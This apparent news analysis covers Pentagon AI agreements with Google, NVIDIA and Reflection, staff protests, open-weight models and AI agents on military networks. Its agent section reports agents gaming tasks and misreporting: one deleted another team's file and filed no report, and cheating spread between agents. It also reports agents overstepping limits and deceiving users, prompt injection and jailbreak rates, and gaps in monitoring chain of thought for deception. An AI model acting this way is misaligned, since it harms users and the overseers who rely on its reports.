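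Google confirmed the amendment but not its wording. Its spokesperson called it a responsible approach to provide "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", on industry-standard terms. The spokesperson also said Google remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Google's examples of its government work were logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. These examples do not include targeting, but they do not limit what the department may do.

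With an ordinary commercial API, a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can scan them for misuse. Managers at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, used the term "API" to reassure staff, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner, then a research scientist there, found the term misleading because he thought no commander would send secret mission details to Google. He guessed that Google instead installs servers inside the military's closed network, and that the department's software sends its requests to those.

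This is only his guess, but it fits the isolation rules for secret clouds. If he is right, API access doesn't let Google see how the department uses Gemini. But if Google keeps the weights locked inside its own servers, the department still cannot retrain the model by itself, as it could with an open-weight model.

The word "commercial" suggests that Google did not build a special military version of Gemini, but that is not entirely reassuring. An anonymous DeepMind researcher saw "huge risks" in using general-purpose models that nobody had trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons. The researcher thought today's models were too slow and too large to run inside a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later models.

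Turner also raised a problem that has little to do with the Pentagon's intentions. Developers look for deception by a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. He expected that a closed military network would by default have nobody trained to do this. A model pursuing its own goals would then be harder to catch, and it would have access to powerful people and systems. He hoped the military would develop the expertise itself, with help from CAISI, the government's center for testing AI, rather than have Google's engineers read military secrets.

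### The letter and Kent Walker's reply

The open letter to Pichai had more than 560 signatures when the first reports of the deal appeared, and soon had more than 600. Over 20 of the signers were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to The Next Web. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signers came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions. A week later, one researcher put the total at around a thousand.

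The signers wanted Google to reject all classified work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026), they wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", and that working closely with the technology gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses. They argued that harmful uses on a classified network could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

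The employees were right about the networks, as Anthropic's experience with Claude had shown. But their demand would also have ruled out harmless work, such as translating secret documents or planning truck repairs. Turner thought the letter set the wrong limit, but he signed it because he preferred that limit to none.

Turner had been trying to stop a deal since February. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and encouraged Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which Dean did. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would rule out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, but allow uses such as missile defense. Under the proposal, a review body would have advised on contracts, and a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any case where management overruled the body. Demis Hassabis,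 DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says they never gave him an assessment, and that managers kept insisting Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

This account gives only one side, and Turner declined to describe his private lunch with Dean. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, so the proposal could have worked only if Google had been willing to walk away. The campaign may still have had some effect. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that the Google signatures on the court brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company, since it had dropped a military contract before.

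After Google signed, Turner posted on X that the company had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" and called the deal "shameful".

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to the employees in a memo on April 28 (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He argued that "staying engaged with governments, including on national security," would help democracies benefit from responsible technology (TechYes, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, citing the Financial Times). Google also told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement and that many colleagues had not heard of it.

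Walker's argument is a fair answer to the letter, which opposed a whole category of government work, but not to Turner, who accepted military work and objected to the terms. A company can help democracies and still insist that the terms use "must not" instead of "should not".

Google probably accepted the weaker wording for more practical reasons. Anthropic's experience had just shown that refusing could hurt a company. In a March memo to managers, Turner had predicted that Google would give in, partly because it had many government contracts to lose and was exposed to antitrust action.

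### Google's exit from the drone contest

Two months earlier, on February 11, Google told the government it was withdrawing from a $100 million prize challenge to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, citing a Bloomberg report. This appears to be the contest in which xAI made a full bid and OpenAI a limited one.

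Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that it withdrew after an ethics review. The records do not prove that the review was the only reason, but a company of Google's size could surely have staffed a project it wanted.

The withdrawal suggests that Google still refuses to build some products for weapons, and even Turner took it as a sign that the company's ethics review sometimes affects its decisions. But reviewers need a description of a project to judge it, and under the April amendment the department does not have to tell Google what it uses Gemini for. An office could in principle ask Gemini to turn an officer's words into instructions for drones, which is close to the task Google had declined. Google seems to limit what its own engineers build but let the department decide how to use a general-purpose model.

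### The 2018 pledge and its removal

This limit is much looser than the one Google set in 2018. After the protest over Project Maven, in which about 4,000 employees signed a petition, the company published AI principles that listed "applications we will not pursue", including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That year Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion contract because of the principles, according to Turner.

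On February 4, 2025, Google removed both prohibitions in an update whose announcement Hassabis co-wrote. According to Turner, the company now judges projects by whether their benefits "substantially outweigh the harms". Hassabis has told staff that nothing about the principles has changed, and that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. His first claim is hard to defend, because Google replaced a promise never to do something with a promise to weigh it up each time.

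The old pledge might not have stopped the April deal, though. Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure people, so Google could have argued that the pledge allowed it. The employees in 2018, by contrast, objected to a contract with a known task. The pledge would have been most useful as a reason to demand firmer terms.

In 2018, Hassabis, Dean and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg also personally signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that they should explain how staying at Google fits the pledge, renounce it, or leave the company. A signer could reply that selling a general-purpose model does not amount to supporting such weapons, especially when both parties have written that it should not be used for them without human control. But that statement is not binding, which weakens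 the reply.

### Resignations and the union vote

The protest did not grow into another Maven revolt. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had made organizing harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google was also no longer unusual in doing such work, since OpenAI and xAI had already signed agreements.

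News of Turner's resignation had spread by mid-July, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). At that point he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security, who wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". Dean had also left by August 5, but Turner found no public information connecting Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

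*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after news of the deal. She formally resigned on October 20. Google's cloud contract with Israel had troubled her for longer than the Pentagon deal, so her departure was only partly a response to the April amendment.

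Liguori won a policy change, though not on military work. She publicized a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that bars staff from ever disparaging the company. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that a Google executive told UK staff in early November that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize Google after leaving. Former employees can now speak about military contracts with less fear of a lawsuit.

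The protest's most lasting result may be a union. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for recognition, according to the union's figures in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Only union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what the whole office thought. The members wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body, let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, and stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries. On May 20, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026).

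As of December 1, an election among about 1,200 London employees was approaching, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Her account relies on Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, who think that Google cannot easily replace its researchers. They told her that management believes the union can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If that position holds, the employees could win the election and still have no right to negotiate over the Pentagon contract.

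## Open-weight models from NVIDIA and Reflection

NVIDIA and Reflection both develop open-weight models, which the department can retrain and run without the developer's knowledge. Google reportedly has to loosen its filters when the government asks, but the department would not need to make such a request to NVIDIA or Reflection.

A developer usually teaches a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should turn down. Anyone who has the weights can train it to comply instead, using similar requests paired with full answers. This retraining costs far less than building a model, and engineers can do it inside a closed network, where the developer would never see the new version.

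### Who controls the model

Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude on closed networks either, but no public information suggests that the department could retrain it. With open weights, the department may alter a model itself and keep it after a dispute with the developer.

| | Closed model on a secret network | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can retrain it | The developer, unless the contract gives others the right | The department or a contractor it hires |
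| Who can change its filters | Depends on the contract | The department |
| Who sees what staff ask | The department, and anyone the contract admits | The department |
| After a dispute | The developer can withhold new versions and contest further use | The department keeps its copy |
| Who fixes faults | Mainly the developer | The department or a contractor, unless the developer publishes a fix |

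Unless the May agreements add restrictions, the license is the only limit on how the models are used. Reflection's model, Beam, has the Apache 2.0 license, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard software license that doesn't forbid specific uses, such as surveillance or weapons. NVIDIA's terms may be a little stricter. The NVIDIA Open Model License, as quoted for one of its Cosmos models, includes a warning for users who "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail. The license for Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of language models, may differ. Even a strict license would be hard to enforce, because the company would have to find out about a breach on a network it can't see.

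NVIDIA and Reflection gave up little by accepting "lawful operational use", because a company that lets anyone download and alter its models has already given up most of its control over them. Their presence on the May list is therefore weak evidence that developers in general accept the department's terms.

### Why the department wants open weights

Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department" when he explained the agreements on CNBC, Breaking Defense reported. He presented it as part of "diversity of supply".

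The dispute with Anthropic suggests a more specific reason for wanting open weights, which is the government's fear that a supplier might train a hidden restriction into a later version. With open weights, the department can keep using the version it has tested, and the supplier cannot withdraw or change it during a war.

Open weights don't completely remove the worry, because unwanted behavior could already be in the first version. Access to the training data would help the department look for it. NVIDIA published training datasets and recipes along with the weights of its Nemotron 3 Super model, according to *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. But Reflection planned in 2025 to keep its datasets and full training methods private, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. The department could in principle inspect a Nemotron model's training data, but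 it would need Reflection's cooperation to inspect Beam's.

Open-weight models also suit closed networks because they don't need a connection to the developer. On June 30, Palantir introduced a product that lets government agencies run Nemotron on isolated systems. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies could train the models on their own data and would own the resulting weights. For example, an office could train a model on its logistics records without sending them to an AI company.

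The department's remaining reason is competition with China, whose developers lead in open models. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Nemotron ranked sixth in usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. It was the most-used American model there, and the next American open model ranked 19th. A Chinese model on a closed network could not send secrets to China, but the department would still have to worry about what its developer had trained it to do.

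The companies encourage this reasoning. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, said that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a statement hosted by NVIDIA, argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem and not on a single frontier model. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in that ecosystem, because organizations that run their own models need chips.

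### What the department takes on

The most obvious drawback of open models is that they perform worse than closed ones in many cases, as Forlini noted. Staff who already have ChatGPT and Grok on a secret system would have little reason to give a difficult analysis to a weaker model. An open model makes more sense for a narrow, repetitive task, where training on the department's own data can make up for less general ability.

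The department would also have to repair faults and watch for misuse, which a developer normally does. It would have to test each new version too, because retraining can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. A model trained on secret documents may repeat parts of them, so staff would have to protect its weights as carefully as the documents.

Public weights create a further security problem, because a foreign intelligence service can download the same model and search at leisure for prompts that mislead it, some of which may also work on the military's version. Reflection, by contrast, argues in its mission statement that open systems are safer because more researchers can find and fix their weaknesses. Both effects are real, but the department benefits from other people's fixes only if it installs them.

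By default, nobody from the developer watches for misuse of an open-weight model or deception by it. Alex Turner worried that, under Google's deal, closed networks would lack people trained to spot deception. That worry applies at least as much to open models, though having the weights would let the department's own researchers examine them more closely than they could a closed model. How much open weights reduce safety depends largely on whether the department hires people trained to spot deception, and it has published no plan to do so for NVIDIA's or Reflection's models.

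### What NVIDIA's agreement covers

The department's announcement does not name an NVIDIA product. TechSpot, which gives the clearest account, wrote that the agreement centers on Nemotron models, which are designed to support agents. This fits Michael's remarks on CNBC, where he distinguished open-source suppliers from infrastructure companies.

The agreement may also include software or hardware. NVIDIA offers agencies a design called AI Factory for Government, which combines its chips and servers, its AI Enterprise software and Nemotron. That design reflects what NVIDIA wants to sell and doesn't show what the department agreed to in May. The agreement also has no known connection to the autonomous drones that reportedly run on NVIDIA chips.

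Neither side has published the terms or a price. The department could have downloaded Nemotron for free without an agreement, so it presumably wanted something more, such as technical support, help with retraining, or software for running the models. Alternatively, the agreement may be mainly a statement of intent, and the department may pay nothing.

Nemotron was already competitive with other open-weight models when the department chose it. Its Super version has 120 billion parameters, uses 12 billion at a time, and can take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). According to *Nvidia's Open Salvo*, Super was the fastest model of its size on release and the first American model since Meta's Llama 4 to lead the open-weight field.

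It is unclear whether the department runs Nemotron on any classified network. Palantir's June product is for isolated government systems, and NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* mentions national security. Palantir also makes Maven, so it would be a natural supplier of Nemotron to the military, but Michael did not mention Nemotron when he described Maven's models in September.

Open weights give an agency only partial independence from its vendors. An agency that retrains Nemotron with Palantir's product owns the resulting model, but it still depends on Palantir for the software that connects the model to its data, and on NVIDIA for the chips.

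### Reflection before it had a model

Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in New York in March 2024. Antonoglou is its president and chief technology officer. In October 2025, the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. NVIDIA led the round with about $800 million, according to Particle News, enough to buy roughly a tenth of the company. The other investors included the venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed, Singapore's investment fund GIC, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. By April 2026, Laskin was putting the company's valuation at $25 billion.

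All this money was for a model that did not yet exist. In an interview published in February in *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026), Antonoglou said he hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later in the year. Reflection still had not released a model on May 1, when the Pentagon counted it among the frontier AI companies. Curry (2026) suggested in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* that the department might get access to private early builds. That would make the choice easier to understand, but neither side has confirmed it.

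### Beam

Reflection announced its first model, Beam, on October 5 and released the weights on October 16, more than five months after the Pentagon's announcement. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. It handles only text, according to the AI newsletter Turing Post, so it can't analyze satellite images or drone video.

Reflection designed Beam to solve problems with few tokens. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results, the company penalized Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that if engineers apply this penalty carelessly, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up uses the fewest tokens. To address this, Reflection had Beam make more than 100 million practice attempts over four weeks on 10,500 NVIDIA chips.

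The results are respectable but far from Antonoglou's hopes:

| Test | Beam's result | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection's own benchmarks | Similar to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from July that its developer replaced in August | Reflection |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, computer tasks on a command line | Below the top Chinese models | The companies themselves |
| Artificial Analysis index | 30 points, tenth among open-weight models | Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm |
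| The same index after a change of scale | About 17.7 points, against 46.5 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis |

The two index scores come from FutureSearch's forecasts of Reflection's prospects. The score fell from 30 to 17.7 because the scale changed, not because the model got worse. FutureSearch noted that even Inkling 2 Small, from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, scored about 30.6 on the new scale.

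Beam's efficiency may matter more to the Pentagon than its rank, because the department is short of computing power. Reflection claims that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power of comparable models (Pogorelec, 2026, *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*). Artificial Analysis found early signs that Beam uses unusually few tokens for a model of its ability. However, Reflection's published comparison leaves out DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for efficient models.

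There is no public evidence that Beam runs on a classified network. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models would have put it on one by mid-November, but a delay of a few months would not be surprising because Reflection is a new supplier with a new model.

Reflection's future is also uncertain. Reflection or SpaceX can end their computing lease on 90 days' notice, according to FutureSearch. In October, NVIDIA was in early talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). NVIDIA could also hire Reflection's staff and take over its technology without a full purchase, which might avoid a long regulatory review, according to Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (2026).

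A purchase would leave the department with one dedicated open-weight supplier instead of two, which is a poor result for a policy of diversity. But the department could keep running Beam's published weights even if Reflection closed, and would need another source only for later versions.

### How the department chose Reflection

Senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth in her July 6 letter why the department had chosen a company that had not publicly released a model, and what criteria it had used. She also asked whether any official had communicated about the award with Donald Trump Jr. or with people representing or related to him.

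Her question about criteria is fair even without the Trump connection. Meta had published large open-weight models, so Reflection was not the only American candidate. The department may have seen promising early builds, or may have valued Reflection's attention to where its training data comes from, which Laskin promoted as a way to win government trust. It has not publicly given either reason.

The question about Trump Jr. concerns the financial interest of his firm, 1789 Capital, in Reflection. Bloomberg Law's *1789 Said to Join Nvidia in Backing DeepSeek Rival Reflection AI* (2025) reported that 1789 had invested $100 million, citing an unnamed person familiar with the deal. 1789 declined to comment, but it appears among the investors in the October 2025 round. The stake gave the firm a reason to want Reflection to win government business, but it is not evidence that Trump Jr. or anyone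 else contacted the department. Reflection's valuation had already tripled before the Pentagon's announcement, so unless investors expected the agreement, most of the known increase in the value of 1789's stake did not depend on it.

The evidence is stronger for another company in 1789's portfolio, the rare-earth startup Vulcan Elements. Representative Jamie Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, cited ProPublica's report that a White House adviser close to Trump Jr. had initiated a request for a $620 million Pentagon loan to Vulcan. In his August 26 letter to 1789, Raskin singled out Vulcan and three other companies, but not Reflection. He also demanded a list of all of 1789's investments and the firm's records of its contacts with federal officials. Those records could help answer Warren's question.

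Warren and other senators had already asked the Pentagon's inspector general on August 4 to review awards made since January 2025 to companies affiliated with the Trump family (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process*, 2026). The request could cover Reflection if the inspector general counts 1789's investment as an affiliation. The senators complained that the only reassurance they had received was a March statement that the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital was committed to "the highest ethical standards". That statement came before the Reflection agreement and concerned an office that makes loans and investments.

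The department has not publicly answered Warren's questions about Reflection. No one has shown that Trump Jr. or Pentagon officials did anything wrong in the company's selection.

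## AI agents on military networks

A chatbot's mistake does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent may send a mistaken e-mail or wrongly change a record before anyone notices. The known contract terms mostly concern what the department may use a model for. With agents, it also matters how much the model may do before a person checks its work.

### A supply plan, step by step

An agent is a language model running in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search or a form to fill in. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks its next step. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the software stops it.

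Suppose a planner asks an agent to keep a brigade supplied with fuel for ten days.

| What the agent does | What could go wrong | How a person could check |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers stock reports and messages | It uses an old report, or obeys an instruction that someone hid in a document | Look at the list of sources and their dates |
| Works out how much fuel to order | It reads liters as gallons | Repeat the sum in ordinary software |
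| Drafts the plan | It sends all the fuel by one exposed road | Read the draft before anything happens |
| Files the requests | It has too much access and cancels another unit's order | Approve each request, and limit what the agent can change |
| Reports back | It reports success although two requests failed | Compare the report with the supply system's own log |

The longer a task is, the more likely an agent is to make a mistake. If each step has a 98% chance of going right and mistakes are independent, an agent will complete a 20-step task without a mistake about two times in three. This is only a rough guide, because good agents catch some of their own errors.

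Security researchers call an instruction hidden in a document an "indirect prompt injection". It works because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and can't always tell them apart. A closed network keeps outsiders from writing to the agent directly, but staff bring outside documents onto these networks, and an insider could plant a malicious one.

The best time for a person to step in is just before the agent files the requests, when a mistake has wasted only time and has not yet sent out any trucks. But a planner who sees only a polished draft may not notice that one figure came from a three-week-old report, so the draft needs to show where each number came from.

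In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that Indo-Pacific Command was developing a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which he called "an AI-native decision layer for sustainment and risk". He did not say whether the tool only advises planners or also files requests.

### Agents in the department's plans

The July 2025 awards were for "agentic AI workflows", which the CDAO did not describe. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy was more specific. Its Enterprise Agents project was to write "the playbook for rapid and secure AI agent development and deployment" in office work. Its Agent Network project was to cover everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

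The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes a narrower system, Agent Network, which the department launched in June. The system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The department said the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It named Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates agents, as contractors.

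It is unclear whether the department gave up on "kill chain execution" or was describing only a first version. Even the narrower system has considerable influence, because a commander who gets three options within seconds doesn't see the ones the agents left out.

Other agents would act without waiting for a person. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to read its network sensors and automatically carry out defenses against hackers, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). Automation makes sense because an attack can spread through a network faster than staff can approve each response. But an Army official worried that vulnerable agents would give attackers more targets: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

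Army Cyber Command has gone further, though only in planning. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported that the command's Task Force Lexington had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made of agents, including network analysts. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in September that the department was still looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, according to Harper.

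### What the count of agents measures

The department's May announcement credited GenAI.mil users with "deploying hundreds of thousands of agents". Officials gave quite different numbers around the same time.

| 2026 | Count | What officials counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | over 103,000 | agents "built" | Breaking Defense |
| April 23 | 100,000 | agents "built" | DefenseScoop |
| May 1 | "hundreds of thousands" | agents users were "deploying" | May announcement |
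| May 14 | over 60,000 | agents the platform "has deployed" | Stanley |

The mid-April figure is the best documented. An anonymous official gave it in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026), along with a count of how often staff used the agents. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) gives the rounder number from Jacob Glassman, a research official.

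Staff had built the 103,000 agents in just under five weeks, or about 21,000 a week. At that pace they would have built roughly 145,000 by May 1, which is short of "hundreds of thousands". Staff may have sped up, or the department may have counted shared copies. Stanley's lower figure could exclude agents that people built but never used. It could also be out of date, since he cited 1.2 million GenAI.mil users two weeks after the department had announced 1.3 million.

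Most of these agents were rarely used. The official told Breaking Defense that staff were running about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is an average of fewer than two per agent, and because a popular agent can have thousands, many of the others must have gone unused.

The agents that staff make with Agent Designer, a no-code tool in Google's Gemini, are agents only in a loose sense. Google introduced the tool on March 10 (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* calls the products "custom AI assistants" that can perform multi-step tasks, such as writing after-action reports and memos about images. Most of these examples end in a document for a person to read.

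This probably explains why an official told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents." Some personnel could already use Agent Designer by then, since a department task force had trained sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. But the official also complained about what the model could not connect to, so the official most likely wanted agents that act in other software, while the department was counting reusable assistants. In the fuel example, GenAI.mil's assistants could draft the plan, but the planner would still have to file the requests.

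The platform's agents can also be used for higher-stakes work. Stanley gave "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" as one use and praised the agents for replacing "static manuals". A manual can be out of date, but every reader gets the same answer from it, and a lawyer has usually checked it.

### What the May agreements let agents do

The U.S. Department of War has not published any rule from the May agreements on what AI agents may do on classified IL6 or IL7 networks. Its announcement mentioned agents only in the paragraph on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. The term "lawful operational use" does not distinguish between a model that answers a question and one that files a request.

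Several details suggest that the agreements cover agents. OpenAI and Google agreed to classified work by amending their 2025 awards, which were for agentic workflows. TechSpot reported that NVIDIA's agreement centers on models designed for agents. These details don't establish which tools an agent may use on a classified network, or when it must stop and ask for approval.

The reported limits are not much more specific. AP's source mentioned human oversight of autonomous missions, but only for one unnamed company. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions applies only where other rules require human approval, so it would not stop an agent from filing a fuel request if no rule requires a person to approve it.

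Agent Network is the strongest sign that agents will work with classified data, since it scans intelligence systems. But the department did not give Agent Network's classification level or name the language models it uses. In September, James Mazol promised to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks, but his promise covered models in general, not permission for agents to act.

### How often agents cheat

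The best current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, published in December. It includes a test of "reward hacking", or cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. One agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

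| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The article also lists NVIDIA's open model among the worst performers. Two Claude models from Anthropic, the company the department excluded, cheated in 4.1% of runs.

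All five models in the table come from companies on the May list, but their results differ greatly. Emil Michael praised both ChatGPT and Grok as replacements for Claude in Maven, yet OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7 scored near opposite ends of the range on this test. The department has not named the versions it runs, and military versions may behave better or worse than the ones tested because their training, filters and tools can differ. The test also doesn't measure honest mistakes, such as using an old stock report.

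Even a rate as low as 0.8%, applied to 180,000 sessions a week, would mean cheating in more than 1,400 of them. The real number would probably be much smaller, because drafting a memo offers fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

Cheating may also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

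Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on later work. When given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results matter for Agent Network, which Stanley called "an interoperable network of AI agents". If its software rejected any plan with inventory figures more than a day old, one agent might change the date on a report, and others might copy it. Vaid's results suggest removing rejected work from the shared record rather than only labeling it. However, the experiments did not involve military tasks, and many planning problems have no automatic test to cheat on.

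Outsiders can also manipulate an agent. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, participants broke the safeguards of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4% of attempts, the worst result among 24 models. An OpenAI model had the best result, at 0.3%. The department can add its own protections to Nemotron, so a military version might be harder to manipulate.

Real incidents are less useful for estimating rates, but they show what can happen. Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent, reportedly deleted a service to rebuild it as a way of upgrading it, which caused a 13-hour outage. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that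 agents also entered real outside systems during tests in 2026 and took unauthorized actions there.

Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) includes a more theoretical objection. Vishal Sikka, a software executive, argued that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it must make things up when a task needs more. This is a real limit on a short answer, but an agent can write out more steps or hand the calculation to ordinary software, which is one of the main reasons to give it tools.

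### Testing and approval

The agents on GenAI.mil have an authority to operate at IL5, which the official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited as evidence of "rigorous security controls". The approval covers how the system protects data, not whether a particular agent gets fuel figures right. For accuracy, the department relies largely on the user, who is supposed to review each draft.

Glassman told a conference in April that the department had lost good people through its resignation program, and that staff were "pressurized" to use the AI tools. With the tools, a smaller office can produce more drafts, but it has fewer people to review them. Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the time saved.

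The Department of Defense has testing rules for larger systems. Its manual *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, meaning testing under realistic conditions, of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers non-binding guidance for earlier stages of development. In June the department promised that Agent Network would undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but it has published no results or minimum standard.

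Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, emphasizes speed. The Department of War memo requires monthly reports on how fast each project deploys, but no equivalent reports on errors. It also calls for rapid "reciprocity" in approvals, under which one office accepts another's authorization. This avoids a lot of duplicate paperwork, but an agent that was safe with read-only access in one office may be able to change records in another. The testing manual is department policy, not statute, so the board that Hegseth ordered could in principle waive it.

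Robert Malpass, a deputy AI chief, said in April that the department's testers had been "working tirelessly" on how to evaluate AI workflows, and added, "I'm on team 'Go Fast.'" Full operational testing is realistic for Agent Network, but hardly for the 103,000 agents that staff built in five weeks. A sensible compromise would be to let anyone build an agent that only writes drafts, but test every agent that can change a record or send a message. The department has not published such a rule. A defense intelligence security official told Washington Technology that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

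## What "lawful operational use" permits

The department announced a single standard, "lawful operational use", for all eight companies, but the contract wording known so far varies by company. In the table, OpenAI's row is based on clauses the company published, Google's on a report by The Information, SpaceX's on what unnamed sources told Axios in February, and Oracle's on its own press release.

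| Company | Wording of the clause | Stated limits | Who controls the safety stack | Right to refuse or veto | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
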